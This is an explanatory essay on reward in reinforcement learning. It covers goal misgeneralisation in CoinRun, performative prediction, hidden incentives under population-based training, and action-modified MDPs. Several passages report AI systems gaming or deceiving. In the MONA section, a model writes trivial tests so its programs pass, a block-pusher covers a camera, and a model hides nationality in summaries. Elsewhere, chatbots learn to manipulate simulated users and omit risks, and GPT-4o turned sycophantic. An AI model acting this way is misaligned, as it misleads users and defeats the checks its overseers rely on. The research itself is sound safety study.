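Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restates Turner's point for people who were taught reinforcement learning through the example of giving a dog biscuits. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting has an incentive to sit, but Ringer argues that in ordinary reinforcement learning the model never gets anything. If it had experiences, it would repeatedly wake up with no memories, take some actions and lose consciousness, with slightly different inclinations each time. He compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the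 rest. Repeating this eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog has ever had a biscuit, which Ringer calls selection rather than incentive.

Ringer proposes testing arguments about trained models by rewriting them without the word "reward". He applies this to the claim that models trained on human approval will deceive people to get more reward, which splits into two versions. In the first, people sometimes approve of an answer only because it misled them, and training makes such answers more common. This doesn't require the model to have a goal, but misleading answers do have to occur during training. In the second, training produces a model with an internal goal that closely tracks people's approval, and the model deceives people because that serves the goal. This version requires an explanation of how the model acquired the goal. Both remain possible, but they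 call for different evidence. Searching the training answers for misleading ones that people approved of would help test the first version but provide little evidence about the second.

Ringer goes too far when he says that because the model doesn't see the reward, it should be obvious that no learned goal will be "get more reward". People pursue things they have never seen. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how companies train language models, so it could represent the reward without receiving it.

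The dogs are also a poor picture of gradient descent, as one reader pointed out. A breeder can select dogs that sit without knowing why they do, whereas gradient descent calculates how each number in the network affects the behaviour. The reader suggested instead imagining a trainer who watches a single dog's brain as the dog responds, edits the brain to make sitting more likely, wipes the dog's memory and tries again. This is closer, but while REINFORCE calculates exactly how the network's numbers affect the chance of an action, it has to learn by trial, as a breeder does, how actions affect the reward.

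The difference matters most for rare behaviour. Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that a modified policy gradient follows this equation exactly when the policy is a plain table of scores. Ordinary gradient ascent does not, although *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that it comes close. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the score for option $i$ changes at the rate

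$$\dot{z}_i = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the option's probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The extra factor $\pi_i$ makes rare options slow to start. If there are two options and the better one has a probability of 1 in 1,000, its odds at first grow about 500 times more slowly than they would under the replicator equation with the same step size. A loophole that would take over a breeding population in a few dozen generations could therefore remain rare through a long run of plain policy gradients.

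### The program that ran past the coin

An experiment with a video game shows how far a policy's behaviour can depart from its training reward. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game from the pixels on the screen. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the network learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

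Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system remains capable in a new situation but scores badly because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. The reward function had no loophole, unlike in the case of the boat that circled the lagoon.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and showed more clearly how little the coin influenced the network. The trained policy got the displaced coin in 59% of levels. A script that cycled through moving right, jumping right and ducking right got it in 55.5%, just by running into it. The trained policy's skill at staying alive could explain the entire difference.

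Ringer writes that the result first confused him and then struck him as a sign of serious trouble, because he had pictured a model that wanted the coin in training and somehow stopped wanting it in the test. The result is easy to explain in terms of selection. Rewarding the coin selected equally for "go to the coin" and "go right", since the two always coincided in training.

The experiment also shows that there can be several candidates for "what the AI wants". Langosco and colleagues used a reward function that rewarded getting the coin, and a training method with two learned parts: an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward and supplies the baseline. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic rated positions just before the wall most highly, so an actor pursuing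 what the critic valued would have stopped there or come back. But in all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

The imagined score-seeker would have done better than the network, having read that only the coin earns points. But a person who had only played the training levels couldn't have told from the scores whether the coin or the wall earned the points either. Changing the training levels helps. When coins were placed randomly in just 2% of them, the network ignored the coin much less often. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the policy to find them anywhere.

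### Systems that do maximise reward

The policies described so far do not take reward as an input, but engineers can build systems that do. A planner predicts the outcome of each course of action, uses the reward function to score each prediction and picks the course with the highest score. The limiting case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward but thinks this has little practical relevance, because he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit.

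Even when a system plans, its incentives depend on exactly what it maximises. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that could alter its own reward function. If the system plans for the reward it will later receive, it has an incentive to *wirehead*, meaning to rewrite the function so that it gives more reward. That incentive disappears if the system judges each predicted future by its current function. For example, a plan to stop collecting rubbish and set the reward to a million scores badly if the current function counts the rubbish collected. A planner that uses its current function this way maximises its reward function but isn't a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

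The writer Gwern Branwen objects that the distinction also fails for learned policies. Suppose a network with no inputs is trained with REINFORCE on two buttons, where only the left one gives a reward. If the rewards then swap, it keeps pressing left. Suppose a second network has a memory, receives the rewards of its earlier presses as input, and is trained on a task where the rewards swap from time to time. After training, with its weights frozen, it responds to a swap differently: it presses the wrong button a few times, gets no reward, and switches to the other. Both networks were trained with the same update rule, but the second has learned a procedure for finding reward, which it runs without further training.

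This is a good objection to any claim that REINFORCE can't produce a policy that tracks reward. Before relying on the algebra above, one has to check whether the policy also receives the reward, or something that reveals it, as an input, as a coding model does when it can read its test results. But the network with a memory may not meet Turner's definition either, because with two buttons there is no task apart from the reward. The network tracks a number on one of its inputs. If an engineer fed it a constant 1 after training, it would probably keep pressing the same button, whatever reward the buttons really gave.

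### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts in the comments on Turner's essay that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but he argues that training pushes them towards seeking reward. Once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. The two would do equally well only if the reward matched the task perfectly, and it almost never does. When a human rater misses a mistake or a test accepts a wrong answer, a policy that takes the rater or the test into account scores a little higher, and gradient descent favours it. In Turner's example the reward does match the task, because the robot's trainer presses the button exactly when the rubbish goes in the bin.

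Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that training won't necessarily produce the policy with slightly higher reward, since other features of the training algorithm can favour one that scores a little less. The outcome also depends on what the system cares about by the time it understands its situation. Verbal argument can't establish whether these considerations outweigh a small but persistent advantage in reward, because that depends on the size of each effect.

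*Physics of RL* offers a simple model of the quantities. Let $p$ be the probability that a system reasons about the reward on a given attempt, $s$ its average reward when it does, and $l$ its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected reward is $ps + (1-p)l$. Treat each of the three as the output of an S-shaped function of one adjustable number, as with $\theta$ in the first two-button example. The pushes that gradient ascent gives to reasoning about reward and to the local skill are then

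$$p(1-p)(s-l) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-p)\,l(1-l).$$

Suppose reasoning about reward is rare at first but works much better, with $p = 0.001$, $s = 0.75$ and $l = 0.25$. The push on $p$ is about 0.0005 and the push on $l$ is about 0.19, so the local skill improves about 375 times faster. As it improves, it closes the gap that gave reasoning about reward its advantage. Turner's expectation therefore looks right for a single training environment. But if reasoning about reward carries over fully between environments and local skills don't carry over at all, the pushes on $p$ add up across environments. With about 375 environments, the pushes on $p$ and $l$ start out equal. More varied training therefore strengthens the case for Christiano's view.

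The numbers are only illustrative, and the essay warns against taking its model too seriously, since the model assumes that effects in different environments add up. A system might also learn general skills, such as arithmetic, that transfer just as well but have nothing to do with reward. Still, the calculation identifies what Turner and Christiano would need to measure: how often the system starts out thinking about the reward, how much that helps, and how well the habit transfers.

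### Acting as if the training reward still mattered

Everitt and colleagues defend the habit that Turner criticises. They agree that a trained agent's goal is "a kind of fiction", which is easiest to see when its weights are frozen and nobody is sending it rewards. But they argue that the agent still acts as if it were optimising the reward it was trained on, so one can use that reward to predict its behaviour. They explicitly take Dennett's intentional stance.

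This is compatible with the algebra, which does not rule out as-if descriptions. But it depends on the agent "knowing" the set-up it faces, either by design or from training, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues state themselves. CoinRun is a case where the assumption fails. "It wants the coin" predicted the character's destination almost perfectly on the training levels but was mostly wrong on the test levels, whereas "it wants to go right" was correct on both.

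The training reward is therefore a reasonable guide to a policy's behaviour in situations like those it trained on. For new situations, it helps to list the other things that went along with the reward during training. For CoinRun, anyone could have listed the coin, the wall and moving right before running any tests. It is harder to predict which of these the policy will pursue. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to prefer features that are easier to learn or more common than the reward. In another of their experiments, they trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, a preference for colour over shape that nobody could have inferred from the reward function.

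## Checking whether learning takes account of effects on future data

The taxi program's predictions had no effect on taxi fares, but the predictions of many models in use change the data those models later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative*. In its example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A person who wanted accurate predictions and noticed this influence might use it to make the world easier to predict. Some learning algorithms end up doing the same, while others with the same objective never do, depending on which consequences of a prediction the update rule takes into account.

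### A forecast that changes the odds

Suppose a website publishes a forecast $\theta$ of the chance that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Drivers who read a high forecast hurry to fill up, so the actual chance of a shortage is $0.3 + 0.5\theta$, which rises from 30% when the forecast is 0 to 80% when it is 1. The website's loss is the squared error, which is $(1-\theta)^2$ if there is a shortage and $\theta^2$ otherwise.

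The operator retrains the website by setting $\theta$ to the share of recent weekends that had a shortage, the value that best fits the records. Starting from 0, the forecast moves to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, and eventually settles at 0.6. It stays there because a forecast of 0.6 produces shortages on 60% of weekends. The expected loss is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$.

A forecaster who foresaw the drivers' reaction would include it in the calculation:

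$$L(\theta) = (0.3 + 0.5\theta)(1-\theta)^2 + (0.7 - 0.5\theta)\,\theta^2 = 0.3 - 0.1\theta.$$

The loss keeps falling until $\theta = 1$, where it is 0.20. The forecast is then less well calibrated, since it gives a shortage as certain when one happens only 80% of the time. But a town with shortages on 80% of weekends is easier to predict than one with shortages on 60%. Retraining also doubles shortages, from 30% to 60% of weekends, though nothing in the procedure favours a forecast for having that effect.

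The slope of the loss shows what retraining leaves out. Writing $p$ for the chance of a shortage, we get

$$L'(\theta) = \underbrace{2(\theta - p)}_{\text{fit to the data}} + \underbrace{0.5\left[(1-\theta)^2 - \theta^2\right]}_{\text{effect on the data}}.$$

The fit term equals $\theta - 0.6$ and the effect term equals $0.5 - \theta$, so their sum is always −0.1. Gradient descent on recorded weekends computes only the fit term, because it treats the records as fixed. It therefore stops at 0.6, even though the true loss keeps falling as $\theta$ rises towards 1.

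The update rule from the two-button example does take account of the effect. If one button announces 0.6, the other announces 1, and the reward is minus the squared error, then the average rewards are −0.24 and −0.20, so the expected update moves the policy towards announcing 1. The other learning rule settles on 0.6, although the town and the measure of success are the same. Perdomo and colleagues point out that any such problem can be recast as reinforcement learning.

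### When retraining settles

A forecast of 0.6 is the best one for the data that it produces itself, and Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest loss once its influence counts. If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data when model $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell$ is the loss, then the stable point $\theta_S$ and the optimum $\theta_O$ satisfy

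$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\, \ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_O = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

On the left, the data stay fixed while $\theta$ varies. On the right, they change with it.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if three conditions hold. The slope of the loss must change by at most $\beta$ times any change in the model or the data. The loss must curve upwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least $\gamma$. Finally, a change in the model must shift the distribution of the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much, where $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1. In the petrol town, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and each retraining halves the remaining distance to 0.6.

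A stronger reaction can prevent retraining from settling. Suppose drivers avoid a road, leaving it clear, when an app puts the chance of a jam at 0.5 or more, and otherwise crowd onto it until it jams. The best forecast is 0 for a clear road and 1 for a jammed one, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever and has no stable point. A forecaster who understood the drivers would announce 0.5 every day and accept a loss of 0.25.

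Perdomo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a stable point can be from an optimum. In the petrol town the limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, so a stable point can be rather far from the optimum when the influence is strong. Neural networks generally don't meet the curvature condition, and retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of a network's predictions instead of its adjustable numbers.

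### Present, revealed and pursued

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used small experiments to test which algorithms exploit their influence on future data. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their name for a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes. Such a change can be desirable, as when a crash predictor's warnings make drivers brake. Snow would also change the data for a predictor that learned on summer roads, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause it.

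The paper calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it shows the behaviour.

In the petrol town, the incentive to announce 1 is present whichever algorithm the operator uses. It is hidden from retraining, which would still be at 0.6 after a thousand years of data. It is revealed to the two-button update, but a short run might not move towards 1, because a difference of 0.04 in average reward is hard to detect in a few weekends of noisy data. Imagining a score-seeker can show us which incentives are present, but not which of them are revealed.

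Experimenters can easily confuse a hidden incentive with one that was too hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore used tasks so simple that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour.

### A bad prediction that pays off later

In their supervised test, a program predicts two random numbers each round. Both have an average of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an expected total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises its expected error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

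Ordinary gradient descent almost never used this trick. It compares each prediction with the number that arrives, which pulls the second prediction towards 0. The calculation doesn't include the reduction in error that the trick would bring in the next round.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, an *outer loop* compares their latest scores, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the step size. Between these comparisons, each learner runs the same gradient descent on the same loss as before. With large populations, the learners often did predict more than 0.5. A learner whose second prediction happens to be above 0.5 has smaller errors in later rounds, so the outer loop tends to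 copy it.

### Playing against one's past self

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent's move is whatever the agent itself did in the previous round. The agent can't see that move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always defects earns −½ a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually multiply rewards from later rounds by a *discount factor*, and cooperating gives the higher discounted total here if the factor is above ½. Krueger and colleagues set it to 0, which makes the learner *myopic*, meaning that it counts only the immediate reward. A myopic learner should defect,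 so cooperation is a sign that the effect of its actions on later rewards has somehow influenced its learning.

Agents trained with REINFORCE and a discount of 0 almost always learned to defect. When population-based training was added, the agents often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals between comparisons. This happened even when the outer loop compared rewards after every round, which is surprising because an agent always does better in the round when it first defects.

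Krueger and colleagues trace an example with five agents who all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. In the next round the new defector earns ½, but the original one earns −½. A round later both earn −½ while the cooperators still earn 0, and the outer loop starts to replace the defectors. Selection on immediate rewards then works against defection, even though defecting raises an agent's immediate reward, because each agent's reward also depends on its own previous move.

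The researchers separated two causes of cooperation. When they used REINFORCE as the outer loop instead, agents cooperated only if it added up rewards over more than one round, so a longer time-scale can be enough by itself. To study the other cause, the correlation between an agent's current move and its previous one, they used Q-learning without an outer loop. Their version of Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. It usually picks the action with the higher average, but picks at random 10% of the time. When an agent mostly repeats its last move, defection usually follows defection, which earns −½, and cooperation usually follows cooperation, which earns 0. The average for cooperating can therefore end up about as high as the average for defecting.

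In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and in longer experiments it kept cooperating for 50,000 rounds. These runs started with one invented memory of a defection that earned −½ and with the previous move set to "cooperate". Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. So a discount of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but these runs are weak evidence of how often ordinary Q-learning would go wrong.

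### A remedy that failed on the news feed

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to hide the incentive again. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for a different learner, and the outer loop compares the two. In both tests this brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level seen in ordinary training, and no Q-learner cooperated most of the time. Context swapping worked less well with small populations and frequent comparisons. Ten learners compared after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method also depends on a delay between an action and its effect, so it would do nothing in the petrol town, where the forecast influences the same weekend it predicts.

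Their last experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each visitor would click and put one at the top. Showing an article always increased that type of user's interest in similar ones. It also changed how likely those users were to return, depending on how much they liked the article. Either effect can make clicks easier to predict, the first by changing what users like and the second by changing who visits.

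With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but the users also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. In a typical run, a single type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built the shift into the simulation, so the evidence is the difference from ordinary training. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60%, and it caused less shift below that.

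Context swapping had no noticeable effect on the shift here, and without population-based training it mainly made learning worse. The copies of the site had developed different audiences, so a network that suited one audience made wrong predictions when it was swapped to another.

A system's objective alone doesn't determine which rational agent to use as a model for predicting its behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary training usually produces behaviour that fits an agent that cares only about the present round. With the same reward code, adding an outer loop can produce behaviour that fits an agent that gives up half a point now for a full point later.

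### Shortening the horizon for a language model

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) changed the horizon in the opposite direction, with a language model and no outer loop. Their model had to solve programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten test cases and received a reward if they were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem well. Then it wrote a program and received a reward for passing those tests.

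Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also strengthens whatever the model did when writing the tests. The model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. In the myopic version, only the reward for the tests affected how the model wrote tests. It earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on the researchers' thorough held-out tests. Both versions tried this approach during training, so a failure to discover it doesn't explain the difference. The set-up is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

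They found the same pattern in a program that pushes blocks into a hole on a grid. The game ends when a camera detects a block going in. With a long enough horizon, the program learned to cover the camera's view with one block and then push both blocks in for double the reward, but with a horizon of one step it didn't.

A short horizon isn't enough to stop a model from learning to influence later steps if the reward already includes later outcomes. In a third task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Myopic training prevented this when a separate model judged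 each summary by its text alone. But when the researchers scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result, the model encoded nationality in the summaries again.

Farquhar and colleagues stress that their method doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step, such as by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. They also expect it to reduce performance somewhat, because a myopic learner can't discover good long-term plans whose value its overseer doesn't recognise.

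### Recommenders in use

Real recommenders' objectives cover different lengths of time. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly train a model to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, then show the items that score highest. The paper describes a Spotify system that also predicts how strong a listening habit the user will form.

A recommender that looks further ahead can be worse for some users. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave after a recommendation they dislike. One category of content pleases 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, while a safer category pleases about 80% of each. A myopic recommender, which counts only the next click, always shows the safer category, and users like about four recommendations on average before they leave.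 Always showing the divisive category raises this average to about 9.6, because the people who like it stay for a long time, though nearly everybody else leaves at once. Driving away about half the audience is therefore the best policy for a recommender that counts users' future clicks.

Field evidence mostly shows that recommenders change their own data, which is easier to establish than whether they take account of doing so. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform promoted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%, and the effect on engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign.

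Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed these videos, so it collected too little data to correct the mistake until the campaign supplied some. If they are right, the recommender was missing engagement that a far-sighted agent would have found by showing a few such videos. Random assignment makes it clear that the campaign increased use, but it is less clear why the increase lasted, since the videos might also have changed what people wanted to watch.

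A more direct test would run two versions of a live recommender with the same objective, give only one of them an outer loop, and measure how the users of each changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, calls for more work on real cases.

### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Language models can learn to influence later ratings when those ratings fall within the part of the conversation that training scores. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a simulated user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, decides, and then continues the conversation. Users who tried it had a good experience and could then give higher ratings. Training greatly increased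 the share of users who took the harmful action, partly because the model learned to leave out the risks.

Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. But in therapy-like conversations, they found that a model could learn to encourage harmful behaviour selectively even if only 2% of users rewarded it. Each conversation began with a new simulated user, so the model couldn't gain by changing someone over weeks. Tests on real users are rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that training on users' reactions increased positive feedback in live tests but also created ways to game that feedback.

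Companies also have outer loops. After an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also said that it tests promising models by giving them to a small number of users and looking at ratings, preferences and usage patterns. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, says users preferred one such candidate and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to validate people. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the same investigation, says the company overruled that team when tests showed that users kept coming back.

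Whether people come back tomorrow affects future data, because those who return supply the next ratings. Here, return visits influenced which model was chosen, much as accuracy did in the outer loop of the simulated news site. But staff made this choice, and a single choice among a few candidates is much weaker selection than thousands of automatic comparisons.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's diagnosis that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few months later, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. A longer horizon can catch harm that takes weeks to appear. It can also reveal an incentive to make people dependent on the product, since the number of returning users rises whether the chatbot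 has helped them or they have just come to rely on it.

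## Checking what the algorithm assumes about its own later actions

The value of an action depends partly on what the system does next, so many update rules include an assumption about the next action. If that assumption is false, the algorithm can settle on different behaviour from another algorithm with the same reward and experience, much as two people who want the same thing can act differently when they disagree about the facts.

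### Estimating what an action is worth

REINFORCE changes the policy directly. Other methods estimate how much reward each action leads to, then pick the action with the highest estimate. The estimate $Q(s,a)$ includes the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus all later rewards, discounted by $\gamma$ for each step of delay. In a small problem, the program can store these estimates in a table.

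*Q-learning* changes one entry of the table after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the step size. The first two terms in the bracket give a new estimate of the action's value, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the action that looks best in the next state. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the update removes a fraction $\alpha$ of it. With a discount of 0, the entry becomes an average of immediate rewards, as in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

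*Sarsa* replaces the maximum with the entry for one particular next action $a'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\Big]$$

The name lists what goes into the update, which is a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action.

Suppose that in some state "forward" gives a reward of 10 and "stall" gives 0, and that the program picks between them at random 10% of the time to keep exploring, so it stalls 5% of the time. Q-learning values the state at 10 because it counts only the best action, leaving out the occasional stall, while Sarsa values it at about 9.5. The gap closes if the program gradually stops exploring.

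### A robot with a faulty motor

In the next example, that state comes at the end of a path. A robot starts at a fork, with a discount factor of 0.9. Action A takes it to a ramp, where "forward" gives a reward of 10 and "stall" gives 0. Action B takes it to a place where it always gets a reward of 6. Neither A nor B gives any immediate reward. At the ramp, a motor fault makes the robot stall half the time when the policy chooses "forward".

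Suppose the program logs the action the robot actually carried out. Every "forward" in the log is a success, because the program records each failure as "stall". The entries for the ramp settle at 10 for "forward" and 0 for "stall". Q-learning uses the larger entry, so it values A at $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and B at $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, and the robot takes A. But a robot that takes A and always chooses "forward" gets the 10 only half the time, so A is worth only $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$.

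More experience won't correct the mistake, because the Q-learner records each new failure under "stall" too. The incentive to take B is hidden from it, in Krueger and colleagues' sense. A procedure that tries whole policies and compares their total rewards would find that A earns 4.5 and B earns 5.4, and would keep B.

If we treat the Q-learner and the search procedure as agents, both want the same reward, but the Q-learner believes that the motor works, while the search procedure knows about the fault.

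The difference disappears if the program logs the action that the policy *chose*. "Forward" then gives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so its entry settles at 5. Q-learning now values A at 4.5 and picks B. The motor, the reward and the update formula are unchanged, but the fault is now part of how the world responds to "forward", which Q-learning handles without trouble.

Engineers use both kinds of log. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) reviews systems in which a safety check prevents dangerous actions, often by replacing them before they happen. Most of the general-purpose methods it compares learn from the action the policy proposed, and only two learn from the replacement. Learning from the replacement credits the right action for what happened, as Krasowski and colleagues point out, but it trains the policy on an action the policy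 didn't choose.

### Four objectives that usually agree

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed the general case. Several standard reinforcement learning objectives lead to the same behaviour when the system carries out the action its policy chooses, but to different behaviour when something changes that action first. Methods that compare total rewards take full account of such changes, while Q-learning ignores them. Sarsa can behave in two ways, depending on which next action its update uses.

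Langlois and Everitt formalise this by adding one function to the Markov decision process, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that the system carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. For the motor, $P_A(\text{forward} \mid \pi, \text{ramp})$ is half of $\pi(\text{forward} \mid \text{ramp})$, and the other half goes to "stall". The function can also depend on the whole policy, which covers cases such as an inspector who examines a network before letting it act.

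There are four objectives to compare:

1. **Reward maximisation.** Find the policy with the highest expected total $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big]$, where $P_A$ determines the actions.
2. **Bellman optimality.** Find values with $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for the action.
3. **Virtual policy value.** Replace the maximum with the average of $Q(s',a')$ over actions $a'$ drawn from the policy $\pi$.
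4. **Empirical policy value.** Replace it with the average over actions $a'$ drawn from $P_A$, which are the ones the system carries out.

Under the last three, the policy picks the action with the highest value. In an ordinary decision problem, $P_A$ equals $\pi$, so the third and fourth are the same equation, and textbook results show that all four lead to optimal policies.

If something modifies the actions, a policy meets the first objective exactly when it is optimal for the real, modified problem. It meets the second or third exactly when it is optimal for the same problem without the modifications. The proof is that the equations for the second and third objectives don't contain $P_A$, so their solutions can't depend on it.

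The fourth objective accounts for faults in later steps but not in the current one, because the policy compares actions as if it could always carry them out. The difference shows up if the motor's fault is moved to the first decision. The robot can then go forward for a reward of 10, which fails half the time and gives 0, or reverse for a certain 6. The table gives the result for both versions of the problem, when the program logs what the robot did and has stopped exploring. "Virtual" and "empirical" Sarsa are the versions of Sarsa that match the third and fourth objectives.

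| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Choice at the fork | Choice when the fault is in the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9 | 5.4 | A | forward |
| Virtual Sarsa | 9 | 5.4 | A | forward |
| Empirical Sarsa | 4.5 | 5.4 | B | forward |
| Search on total reward | 4.5 | 5.4 | B | reverse |

Langlois and Everitt also prove that the three table-based algorithms reach these solutions in the long run. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, and the system must carry out every action in every state infinitely often. Random exploration may not meet the second condition, since a modification can block some actions altogether. For both kinds of Sarsa, the policy must also settle on the highest-valued actions.

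Empirical Sarsa's objective may also have no solution. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same choice. If the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, the environment carries out action 2 instead. While the policy is even slightly uncertain, action 3 has the highest value, so the policy should choose it every time. Once it does, the value of action 3 drops to −0.8, which is lower than the value of action 1. No policy here is the best response to its own values, so no rational agent with fixed beliefs could stand in for the algorithm.

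### The whisky and the gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, includes one about self-damage. A program steers a figure across a grid towards gold. A flask of whisky on the way gives a small extra reward, but after drinking it the figure often moves at random and takes longer to reach the gold. Programs trained with Q-learning learned to drink the whisky, while those trained with Sarsa learned to go round it.

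The paper explained this by the standard distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods. An *on-policy* method, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy it is following, including its faults. An *off-policy* method, such as Q-learning, learns the value of a different policy, in this case the one that would be best if the system could follow it. On this account, the Q-learning system drinks because it calculates the value of drinking as if a drunk figure would still walk straight to the gold.

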